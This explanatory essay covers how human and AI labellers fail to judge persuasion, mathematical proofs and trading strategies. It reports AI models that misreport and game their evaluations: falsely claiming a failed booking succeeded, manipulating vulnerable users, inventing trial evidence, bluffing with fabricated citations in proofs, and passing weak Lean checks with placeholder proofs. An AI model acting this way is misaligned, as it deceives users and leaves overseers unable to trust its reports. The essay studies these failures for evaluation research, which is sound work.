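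*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models to play the users. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. The theory of partly informed labellers predicts this behaviour when a policy can hide its failures.

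The model could also learn to mislead only the people who rewarded it. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which some users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful impulses. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing unusual. When the researchers used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the study shows what training on such ratings can do but does not measure how often real users give them.

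On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check.

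OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers at the time. The developer Willison (2025) quotes the company's first statement on the withdrawal, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

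OpenAI described this as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The case also concerns everyday conversation, where many users could recognise the flattery within days. Users would not have complained in the same way about a hidden gap in a proof.

Showing evaluators the likely consequences of an output before they rate it may help. *RLHS* did this by simulating what would follow from a model's advice. Models trained on these ratings served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and *RLHS* notes that a simple one may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages.

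### Persuasion without intent to deceive

All of these results can occur without any intent to deceive. If some outputs persuade more than others and training rewards persuasion, persuasive outputs become more common, whether or not the model represents them as true. Deception in the stronger sense would mean that the model represents a claim as false and asserts it in order to make the reader believe it. These two cases are hard to tell apart from the text alone, so researchers have tried to compare what models assert with what they appear to represent as true.

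In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant advised customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's data showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or gave no information either way.

| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
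|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training rewarded immediate satisfaction, and after it more than 80% of answers received the top rating. To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues put the same question to it in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then measured its indifference to the truth as

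index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. An honest model would score near 0, and so would a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model seemed to know about as much as before, but what it knew had less influence on what it told customers. The paper borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to truth.

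*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly different result. The researchers took cases from the records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London and had a model, playing the prosecutor, try to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The evidence for each case was fixed, so they could identify invented claims. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far it shifted the juror's belief. Against a sceptical juror, its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

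The researchers then asked the prosecutor whether its own inventions were true. It sometimes failed to recognise that they were false, and it recognised fewer of them as training went on, even though they were becoming more obvious. It did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to error than to lying. Liang and colleagues found that their model's beliefs survived training, whereas the prosecutor became worse at recognising falsehoods. The tasks, models and tests all differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

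Models' written reasoning is similarly ambiguous. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately, and some of that reasoning appeared to plan how to manipulate users. More often, it contained justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model usually hadn't been given enough of the story to determine the right answer, so in those cases it could not have been lying about the answer, although it may have detected that its quotations were invented.

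Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity could catch misleading outputs. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but not much better than chance on the team's own model. A model that has merely learned what convinces people may show no internal signs of lying, so a detector that relies on those signs may miss its misleading outputs.

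Teaching a model to recognise falsehoods is not enough to stop it using them. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutor models to identify invented evidence almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before. Penalising those tactics in the reward cut their number by more than half but made the models somewhat less persuasive. The penalty worked better against pressure on the juror than against invented or distorted evidence, and it depended on a separate judge that could compare each claim with the full case record.

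## Proofs: one unseen step can void the whole

A mathematical proof is judged by an exact standard, and everything needed to apply it is on the page, apart from the results the proof cites. That should make a proof easier to judge than a prosecutor's speech, but every step has to meet the standard. One false step in a hundred leaves the result unproved until somebody repairs it, though an essay with one false sentence in a hundred may still be good. The flawed proof can read just like a valid one.

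### A short proof that fails

Here is an argument that the square root of 12 cannot be written as a fraction.

1. Suppose √12 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Squaring gives p² = 12q², so 12 divides p².
3. Therefore 12 divides p, and p = 12k for some whole number k.
4. Substituting gives 144k² = 12q², or q² = 12k², so 12 divides q².
5. Therefore 12 divides q as well.
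6. But then p and q share the factor 12, which contradicts step 1. So no such fraction exists.

Step 3 is wrong, because 12 divides 6², which is 36, but doesn't divide 6. Step 5 repeats the mistake, and the other steps are correct. With another number in place of 12, the same six lines can be valid or invalid, depending on the number.

| Number used | Does step 3 hold? | Is the conclusion true? |
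|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No, because √4 = 2 |

With 2, this is the classic proof that √2 is not a fraction. With 12, the conclusion happens to be true, so a labeller who knows the right answer has no reason to suspect the argument. The conclusion reveals the mistake only with 4, where it is false, and on an open research problem nobody knows in advance whether the conclusion is true.

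Spot checks don't help much. Suppose a labeller sees proofs of 100 steps each, half of them valid and half with exactly one false step, which the labeller would recognise on checking it. If the labeller checks 20 random steps of a proof and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is valid rises only from 50% to 56%. After 50 clean steps it is 67%, and after 90 it is 91%. A labeller could infer far more about the rest of an essay from 20 good paragraphs.

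Finding the false step may not settle the label either, because some false steps matter more than others and it takes more mathematics to tell which ones do. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors posted them online and later announced a correction. In one, a reader pointed out a miscalculation in a lemma (a smaller result used on the way to the main one), and the main results survived. In another, the proof of a lemma overlooked one equation, and according to the correction, nobody now knows whether the main result is true.

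### Ten research problems and 39 attempts

The First Proof project, which a group of mathematicians launched in early 2026, tests AI systems on research problems that the contributors have solved but not yet published. In the first batch, in February, models including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs for all ten problems. Only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Companies and members of the public also submitted attempts, and Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet.

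The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves and arranged formal marking. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave ten problems to four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Each system had 24 hours and up to 12 pages per problem. One harness lost an answer to a technical fault, leaving 39 submissions. In June 2026, thirty specialists marked them without knowing which system had written each one. At least two specialists read each submission.

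| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Readily corrected errors, or missing credit to earlier work | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy cannot clearly be saved | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems drew at least one pass, meaning one of the top two verdicts. The best system passed six.

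The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems worked through routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes remarking only that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". One passing submission included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A rejected answer to a problem in tropical geometry was clear and readable, and covered easy material at length, but its crucial step was a single vague paragraph citing important works unrelated to the claim.

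Other submissions used a false citation in place of the missing step. For a geometry problem set by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the earlier Guth paper it named. The theorem was essentially the problem itself, and the model deduced the answer from it in a few lines. For a probability problem, the same model relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. A slightly weaker form of one of them is an open conjecture.

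Training on labels from hurried readers could encourage this style, but a system that can do only the easy parts would also write this way. First Proof did not test which explanation is right.

Two answers to the fifth problem, about an equation with random noise, show the choice a labeller would face. One harness produced a correct and original proof that the referees called essentially flawless, although it left some notation undefined and explained too late why its main lemma mattered. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also gave what it claimed was a complete proof. It correctly identified the key point but cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. The organisers say a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

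Referees also found some correct proofs so clumsy that they took hours to decipher. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". If all 30 referees worked both days of the marking meeting, each submission took about a day and a half of expert time. At that rate, marking two proofs for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts would take about 100,000 expert-days.

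### How far the referees agreed

With that much time, specialists mostly reached the same verdict. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's grade. Referees gave the same submission different grades in nine of the 39 cases, or seven if the organisers' written summaries are right about two of them. They disagreed about whether a submission should pass in only one case. This is good evidence that experts can judge proofs of up to 12 pages, although these referees worked in the same building and could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics.

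The referees agreed much less about the details. Nine of the 17 passing submissions had at least one referee report a mathematical error or gap that needed correcting, but for eight of those nine, other referees reported none. Overall, only about half of the referees who read the nine submissions reported one. The flaws were small, and some referees may have noticed them but thought them too trivial to mention. But a decisive error can be just as small on the page, and these referees were specialists with more time than any labeller gets.

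A stricter requirement for agreement removes many more submissions. To build a test for automatic proof checkers, Barkallah and colleagues dropped the weakest system, which left 29 submissions. They then kept only those that every referee had called essentially flawless, or that every referee had judged to need at least major revisions. Sixteen remained, 13 flawed and three correct. The 13 excluded submissions had all passed, but at least one referee had asked for changes to each. A developer who trained only on unanimous verdicts would therefore have very few good proofs to show a model.

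### A scale that goes below zero

In the second batch, one harness made real progress on Guth's problem and stated plainly that it had not proved the result. The organisers gave it no credit for this admission and rejected its answer, as they did the answer built on an invented theorem.

The third batch, which the organisers marked in October 2026, separated such cases. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and scored exposition and credit to earlier work separately. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. First Proof (2026) says it introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

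Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and referees catch every error. A system that thinks its proof has probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

so it should submit only if q is above one half. When the lowest mark is zero, submitting a proof never costs anything, however poor its chances.

The incentive to bluff depends on how often referees catch the decisive error. If they catch it with probability d and score the proof −1, and otherwise give it full marks of 1, a worthless proof has an expected score of 1 − 2d. BMJ reviewers found 29% of the major errors in one test paper. At that rate, the expected score is +0.42, which strongly rewards bluffing. The penalty discourages bluffing only if referees catch more than half of the bluffs.

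A preference label only records which of two outputs the labeller prefers, so it cannot give either a mark of zero. If one proof is openly incomplete and the other looks complete but isn't, the labeller will usually prefer the first only if they find the flaw in the second.

Five systems took part in the third batch. An average correctness score of at least 0.5 counted as a solution, which allowed for small, easily corrected errors. The academic harness ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, the academic harness MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. A system built on the downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none. Siege left some problems unanswered, but nothing published shows whether the new scoring was the reason. The problems and the marking had both changed since June, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, each of the ten problems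 now had a correct solution from at least one system, and better systems produce fewer false proofs that a labeller could miss.

### What language models miss when they mark proofs

Few developers could hire 30 referees for every round of training, so researchers have tested whether language models can grade proofs instead. A model that can write proofs may not be able to grade them reliably. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy.

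Model graders also tend to score proofs too high. *QEDBench* (2026) compared the scores that LLM judges and human experts gave to university-level proofs. Four of the judges inflated scores, from up to 0.18 for the least inflated of the four to up to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Human experts gave GPT-5 Pro's proofs in graph theory an average of 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.50. If a judge inflates one model's scores more than another's, an error of 0.36 is large enough to reverse that order. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

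Barkallah and colleagues asked language models to find errors that people had already identified in three kinds of document. Their results give a rough idea of how performance falls as proofs get longer and more specialised.

| Documents | Judge | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers to competition problems | GPT-5.4 mini, eight readings | About 90% |
| 100 research papers | GPT-5.4 mini, eight readings | About 60% |
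| First Proof submissions with unanimous verdicts | GPT-5.5, one reading | 54% |

The same model missed about one error in ten in competition answers and about four in ten in research papers. The papers are longer, but their mathematics is also harder, and their own authors had already missed the errors. In the First Proof submissions, even a stronger model with web access missed almost half of what the referees had found.

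A judge is especially lenient with its own work. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues let AI workers review the steps they had just proposed, and the workers rejected three of 831. A fresh copy of the reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted steps and rejected 20, which invalidated the solution to one of the seven problems the workers had supposedly solved. The sample was not random, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

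Many tests also give the grader help that would not exist for a new result. One prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) supplies a correct solution and specific marking guidelines along with the proof. The grader can use these to see where a proof ought to do something difficult, which it would otherwise have to work out for itself.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. It withdrew three the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error, such as a minus instead of a plus, had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A labeller could have checked every line of the other two manuscripts and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in another document.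 OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

Together these make up 2.4% of the collection, but that share includes only papers in which someone had found a problem by then. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while a later report credits outside experts.

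That later report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), says that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof that a computer can check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but he is concerned about the rest of the proofs and thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

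The people able to read the proofs also have far more material than they can get through. The guide to the collection alone is about 40 pages long. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the computer-checked manuscripts first, so that mathematicians could spend their time understanding results rather than looking for mistakes.

### How a proof assistant checks validity

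The computer-checked manuscripts use Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks proofs. Somebody, or some model, first writes the claim in Lean's formal language. The claim that two odd numbers add up to an even one looks like this:

theorem main (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)

In words, for any whole numbers a and b, if both are odd, then a + b is even. The proof comes next, also in formal language. A small core program called the kernel checks whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the stated assumptions or results already proved. If one step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. The argument about √12 would fail at step 3, because "12 divides p" can't be derived from "12 divides p²".

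This means labellers don't have to judge whether the proof is valid. The kernel checks the last page as thoroughly as the first, and a confident tone or tidy layout doesn't affect the result. The detection rate for an invalid step is effectively 1 at any length, so a developer can reward a model for a formal proof without asking anyone whether it looks convincing.

Such a reward still depends on how strictly proofs are checked. Lean lets a writer mark an unfinished step with the placeholder "sorry", and a file containing one can still compile, meaning Lean can process it without a fatal error. The survey by Jiang and colleagues describes audits in which a simple filter, which required successful compilation and searched the text for suspicious words, let through proofs that relied on hidden axioms. A stricter kernel-level check caught some of them. A model trained against the weaker filter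 could learn to pass it with such proofs, which would be reward hacking with no human labeller involved.

The main obstacle to formalising proofs has been the time it takes. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, partly because Lean's libraries lack many of the definitions that modern research uses. But that time is falling quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Finding the proof took 88 hours, and formalising it took another 17. Barkallah and colleagues also report that Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

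### What people still have to judge

Lean can check that a proof proves its formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement is the intended one, and a small mistake can make the statement worthless. Suppose a formal theorem says that every even prime number above 10 is divisible by 7. No such primes exist, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean would accept a proof of it. An audit of five collections of Lean problems, cited by Jiang and colleagues, mechanically confirmed 398 faults, including vacuous statements like this one and false statements.

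A correct formal statement may also cover less than readers assume. One group of results in OpenAI's collection shows that certain functions have no zeros beyond a line at 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about such zeros, puts the line at 1/2. In another group, the formal proofs cover the geometric results but leave out related inequalities in the same manuscripts. Labelling that whole group "formally verified" would hide the omission.

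A specialist still has to read the statement to judge it, and it can hide errors of its own, but this usually takes much less reading. The specialist can read all of a few lines and their definitions and compare them with the original problem, which is not possible with a 166-page argument in a single sitting.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had found existing solutions in papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Formal versions of those proofs would have passed every check. Similarly, three systems in First Proof's second batch solved a problem about twisted strips by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Some of them copied its labels and phrasing and gave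 little or no credit for the argument. The referees passed these proofs because the mathematics was right, but noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of them at once.

Credit for a proof can stay in dispute long after its validity is settled. In late 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to headlines collected by AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, checking it took less than 48 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had still not decided who should receive the money, because its rules predate AI.

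Labellers also have to judge whether anyone can learn from the proof. ProofCouncil solved nine problems in the third batch, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. First Proof judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. It is even harder to score whether a result is worth having. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant. Only one was formally verified.

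Preference labels are better suited to judging a proof's clarity than its validity. If Lean has already accepted two proofs of the same theorem, a specialist can say which one they find easier to follow. A single label covering both validity and clarity is less useful, because the labeller may prefer a proof that clearly explains a false step.

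## Trading strategies: the evidence does not exist yet

A trading strategy is a set of rules for what to buy and sell and when. Unlike a proof, which is already valid or invalid when it is written, a strategy is good only if it goes on to make money at a risk its owner can accept. Suppose an AI model writes two 30-page proposals for a pension fund, each with rules written in code, a rationale and a chart of what the rules would have earned over the past five years. Even a labeller who found every bug in the code and every false sentence in the rationale wouldn't know which proposal is better, because that depends on future prices, and would have to fall back on the chart.

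### How little a track record reveals

The chart comes from a backtest, which runs the strategy's rules on past prices and adds up the gains and losses. Investors usually summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns

A strategy that beats a safe deposit by 8 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

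Luck makes the measured ratio differ from the true one. If daily returns are independent and roughly normal, and the true ratio stays constant, the measured ratio's standard error over T years is about 1/√T. Over five years that is 0.45, so a worthless strategy with a true ratio of zero will show more than 0.45 about one time in six. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this uncertainty for AI systems trading US shares. Over about a year, the median 95% interval for one run's ratio was 3.9 wide, as the formula predicts.

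It takes 16 years of returns to distinguish a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero at two standard errors, since 2/√16 = 0.5. Even then, the measured ratio would fall below 0.5 half of the time. A labeller comparing two strategies has to allow for luck in both records. If their returns are uncorrelated and each record covers T years, the standard error of the difference is √(2/T), so distinguishing a true ratio of 1.0 from one of 0.5 takes 32 years.

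| Length of both records | Standard error of each ratio | How often the strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 looks better than the one with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 57% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 64% |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 79% |
| 32 years | 0.18 | 98% |

Two versions of the same strategy are easier to compare because they rise and fall together, which cancels out much of the luck. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the comparison takes about three years instead of 32. But real markets produce more extreme days than a normal distribution would, and no strategy keeps the same true ratio for 32 years.

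Collecting more labels from the same years would not average out the errors in the table, because backtests over those years are all affected by the same chance market movements. In Wang's runs, leaning away from fast-growing companies saved money in 2022, but in 2020 the systems that leaned towards them earned the most. A reward model trained on a thousand labels based on 2020 alone would learn to score strategies highly if they suited that year.

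### The number of attempts behind the winner

A researcher or a model can backtest hundreds of variants of a strategy in an afternoon, changing the holding period or the list of shares, and present only the one that did best. The chosen variant then fits chance patterns in the test period, which is called backtest overfitting. On average, the best of 100 independent worthless strategies will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 over a five-year backtest, and the best of about 50 will show a ratio of 1.

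This is the same effect as picking the best-looking of many outputs, except that the labeller sees only the winner. Suppose the rival proposal has a true ratio of 0.5 and comes from a single honest backtest. A labeller who picks the higher ratio will choose the winner of the 100 worthless strategies about 90% of the time. This can happen without any false statement in the winning proposal. The code runs and the returns are correct, but the labeller isn't told how many other strategies somebody tried.

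Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for readers who do know the number. It starts from the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce among N attempts:

threshold = s × [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured ratios across all the attempts, z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

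Φ( (measured ratio − threshold) / standard error )

where Φ turns a number of standard errors into a probability. A common requirement is a value above 0.95. The full version also adjusts the standard error for returns that aren't normal. For a five-year backtest that shows a ratio of 1.5, and independent attempts that differ only by luck, the simple version gives:

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
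|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

The same 30 pages are strong evidence if the strategy was the only one tried, but almost none if it was picked from 1,000 attempts. Variants of one idea are similar, so 1,000 of them may count as far fewer independent attempts, but working out how many also requires a record of the search.

Such records are scarce. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) noted that analysts and academics seldom report how many configurations they tried. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Twenty-three reported a number of trials, but 13 of those were counting repeated runs of one configuration, which shows how much the results vary rather than how many configurations the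 researchers tried. Only 17 of the 75 disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it. Half deducted no trading costs, and the median test lasted 12 months, for which the standard error is 1.0. Language models classified the papers for the audit, and the papers came from one curated collection, so the shares may not hold for the whole field.

*What survives honest evaluation? (2026)* describes a system in which a language model searches for strategies and the software logs every attempt, so that each reported ratio comes with a correction for the number of attempts. But the log misses searches made before it began. The model may propose a rule because a published paper found it profitable, and the researchers behind that paper may have tried many others. Zhang cites research showing that most published predictors of returns fail once researchers correct for the number of tests.

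A developer could also skip the labeller and reward the policy directly for a high backtested Sharpe ratio. Training would then be a search for high ratios, and each output would count as another attempt. The best of 10,000 independent, worthless strategies would show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 over a five-year backtest by chance.

### When the model already knows what happened

A backtest is informative only if the strategy relies solely on information that a trader could have had at the time. Using later information is called look-ahead, and a small timing error can cause it. Wang used prices from 2026 to test a simple rule of buying a company's shares for a day after a headline reported good results and betting against them after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test treated each headline as available from the start of the day it appeared and traded at that day's closing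 price. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the close. When the test used each headline only from its minute of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

A careful labeller could find that mistake in the code, but language models also bring future information into a backtest in a way the code doesn't show. A model trained on text up to 2025 has been trained on accounts of how markets moved in 2022 and why. When it "predicts" prices in a backtest on 2022, it may be recalling them. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It (2026)* points out that controlling the data fed to a model doesn't remove knowledge stored in its parameters, and cites evidence that models can reproduce past levels of the S&P 500 share index.

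Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether contamination affects returns. They ran five published trading systems, all built on GPT-4o, over two half-years in which the market rose by about 13 to 14%. One was in 2021, before the model's training data ended, and the other was in 2024, after it. Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period. This is consistent with contamination, but it is weak evidence by itself. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five systems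 were not independent tests because they shared a model, a market and the same dates.

In the researchers' more direct experiments, GPT-4o and two other leading models answered questions about past prices and market events with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the researchers altered the trading systems' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing prices with a random series, 69 to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. A labeller reading the model's analysis of that earnings report could not have known that the prediction didn't depend on it.

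Contamination can also occur when a model only writes a strategy as code and does not place trades. A model whose training data shows which industries did well in 2023 can write a rule that favours them, with a justification on general grounds. The usual protections are to test on prices from after the training data ends, to trade live, or to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. In 51 of the papers Zhang audited, the test might have overlapped with the model's training data, and only one of those papers used any of these protections.

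The protections against contamination conflict with the need for long records. A model released this year can be tested on at most a few months of uncontaminated prices, and the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over three months is 2.0. The model will be out of use before 16 years of clean data exist.

### Later and live results

Results from longer tests and live trading have mostly fallen short of the early claims. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-examined FinMem, a system whose developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 from trading Tesla shares over six months.

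| Test of FinMem | FinMem's Sharpe ratio | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months, as its developers reported | 2.68 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, same six months, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, same six months, rerun with GPT-4o | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, whole period available up to 2024 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 91 randomly chosen shares | −0.25 | 0.32 |

The original 2.68 was weaker evidence than it looked, because with six months of data it is less than two standard errors above zero. In the longer tests, FinMem did worse than buying and holding the random shares, even though the model had an advantage because its training data probably covered most of those years.

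Similarly, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* reports that most systems failed to beat buying and holding when tested on prices from March to July 2025, a period chosen to fall after the models' training.

Wang's benchmark separates skill from the general rise and fall of the market. In 91 runs, six models from four companies traded shares in 56 large US companies through the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. For each run, Wang estimated how much of the return came from holding shares in general, or particular types of share. The rest, called alpha, could reflect skill. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Memory of 2020 and 2022 didn't visibly help, whether or not the models saw the companies' names.

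The raw returns would have misled a labeller into crediting the models with good judgement. In 2022 all six lost less than the market, but on average they had kept more than half of their money out of shares. Their stated reasons were also unreliable. About 29% of decisions in the basic runs cited the news, yet two models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about a different company. These were small and mid-sized models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better.

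Live records also exist, though for an unusual group of traders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of AI agents that trade cryptocurrency according to their users' settings. In the first group, users funded 3,505 accounts with real money, and 16.2% of the accounts made a profit over 21 days. Each trade cost 2.3%, which would make most strategies unprofitable. The second group mostly traded with pretend money at live prices. Its fees were much lower, but it would have lost money even without them. Only 15% of its active accounts were ahead over a week in August, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders do.

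None of these studies follows the same strategies from backtest to live trading with real money, which would be the most direct way to measure how misleading backtests are. The studies also don't show that language models can't devise profitable strategies, since anyone who had such a strategy would have good reason not to publish it.

### What experts and automatic judges can assess

Financial experts can still judge whether an analysis gets its facts right and answers the question. For *AgenticFinBench* (2026), NashNova Research had senior financial experts assess AI answers to real requests, such as to analyse a company's finances. Two experts judged each item independently.

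| What the experts judged | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI system's own sources supported a claim | 93% |
| Whether outside evidence confirmed a claim | 90% |
| Whether an answer met a criterion in the rubric | 85 to 86% |
| Which of two answers was better, with ties allowed | 71% |

Agreement was lowest on the judgement that a preference label records. Ties and legitimate differences over what a client needs may explain part of the gap. The experts seem to have given weight to accuracy, though. In pairs where deducting points for factual errors reversed which response scored higher, they preferred the response with the higher corrected score 66% of the time and the one with the higher original score 20% of the time. They had not seen the error checks.

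The requests were mostly for research and explanation, so agreement about full trading strategies could well be lower. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of future returns. In 2006, a panel of bankers would probably have agreed, for the same mistaken reasons, that buying mortgage-backed securities was a better strategy than betting against them.

Whether a strategy's backtest was run honestly and follows the client's instructions can be checked today, but labellers can miss faults here too. In *FinCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had AI systems interview an investor, played by a language model, then find data, build a backtest and deliver a report. The investor approved 35 of the 150 deliveries, but all 35 failed at least one check by a program that recalculated the results.

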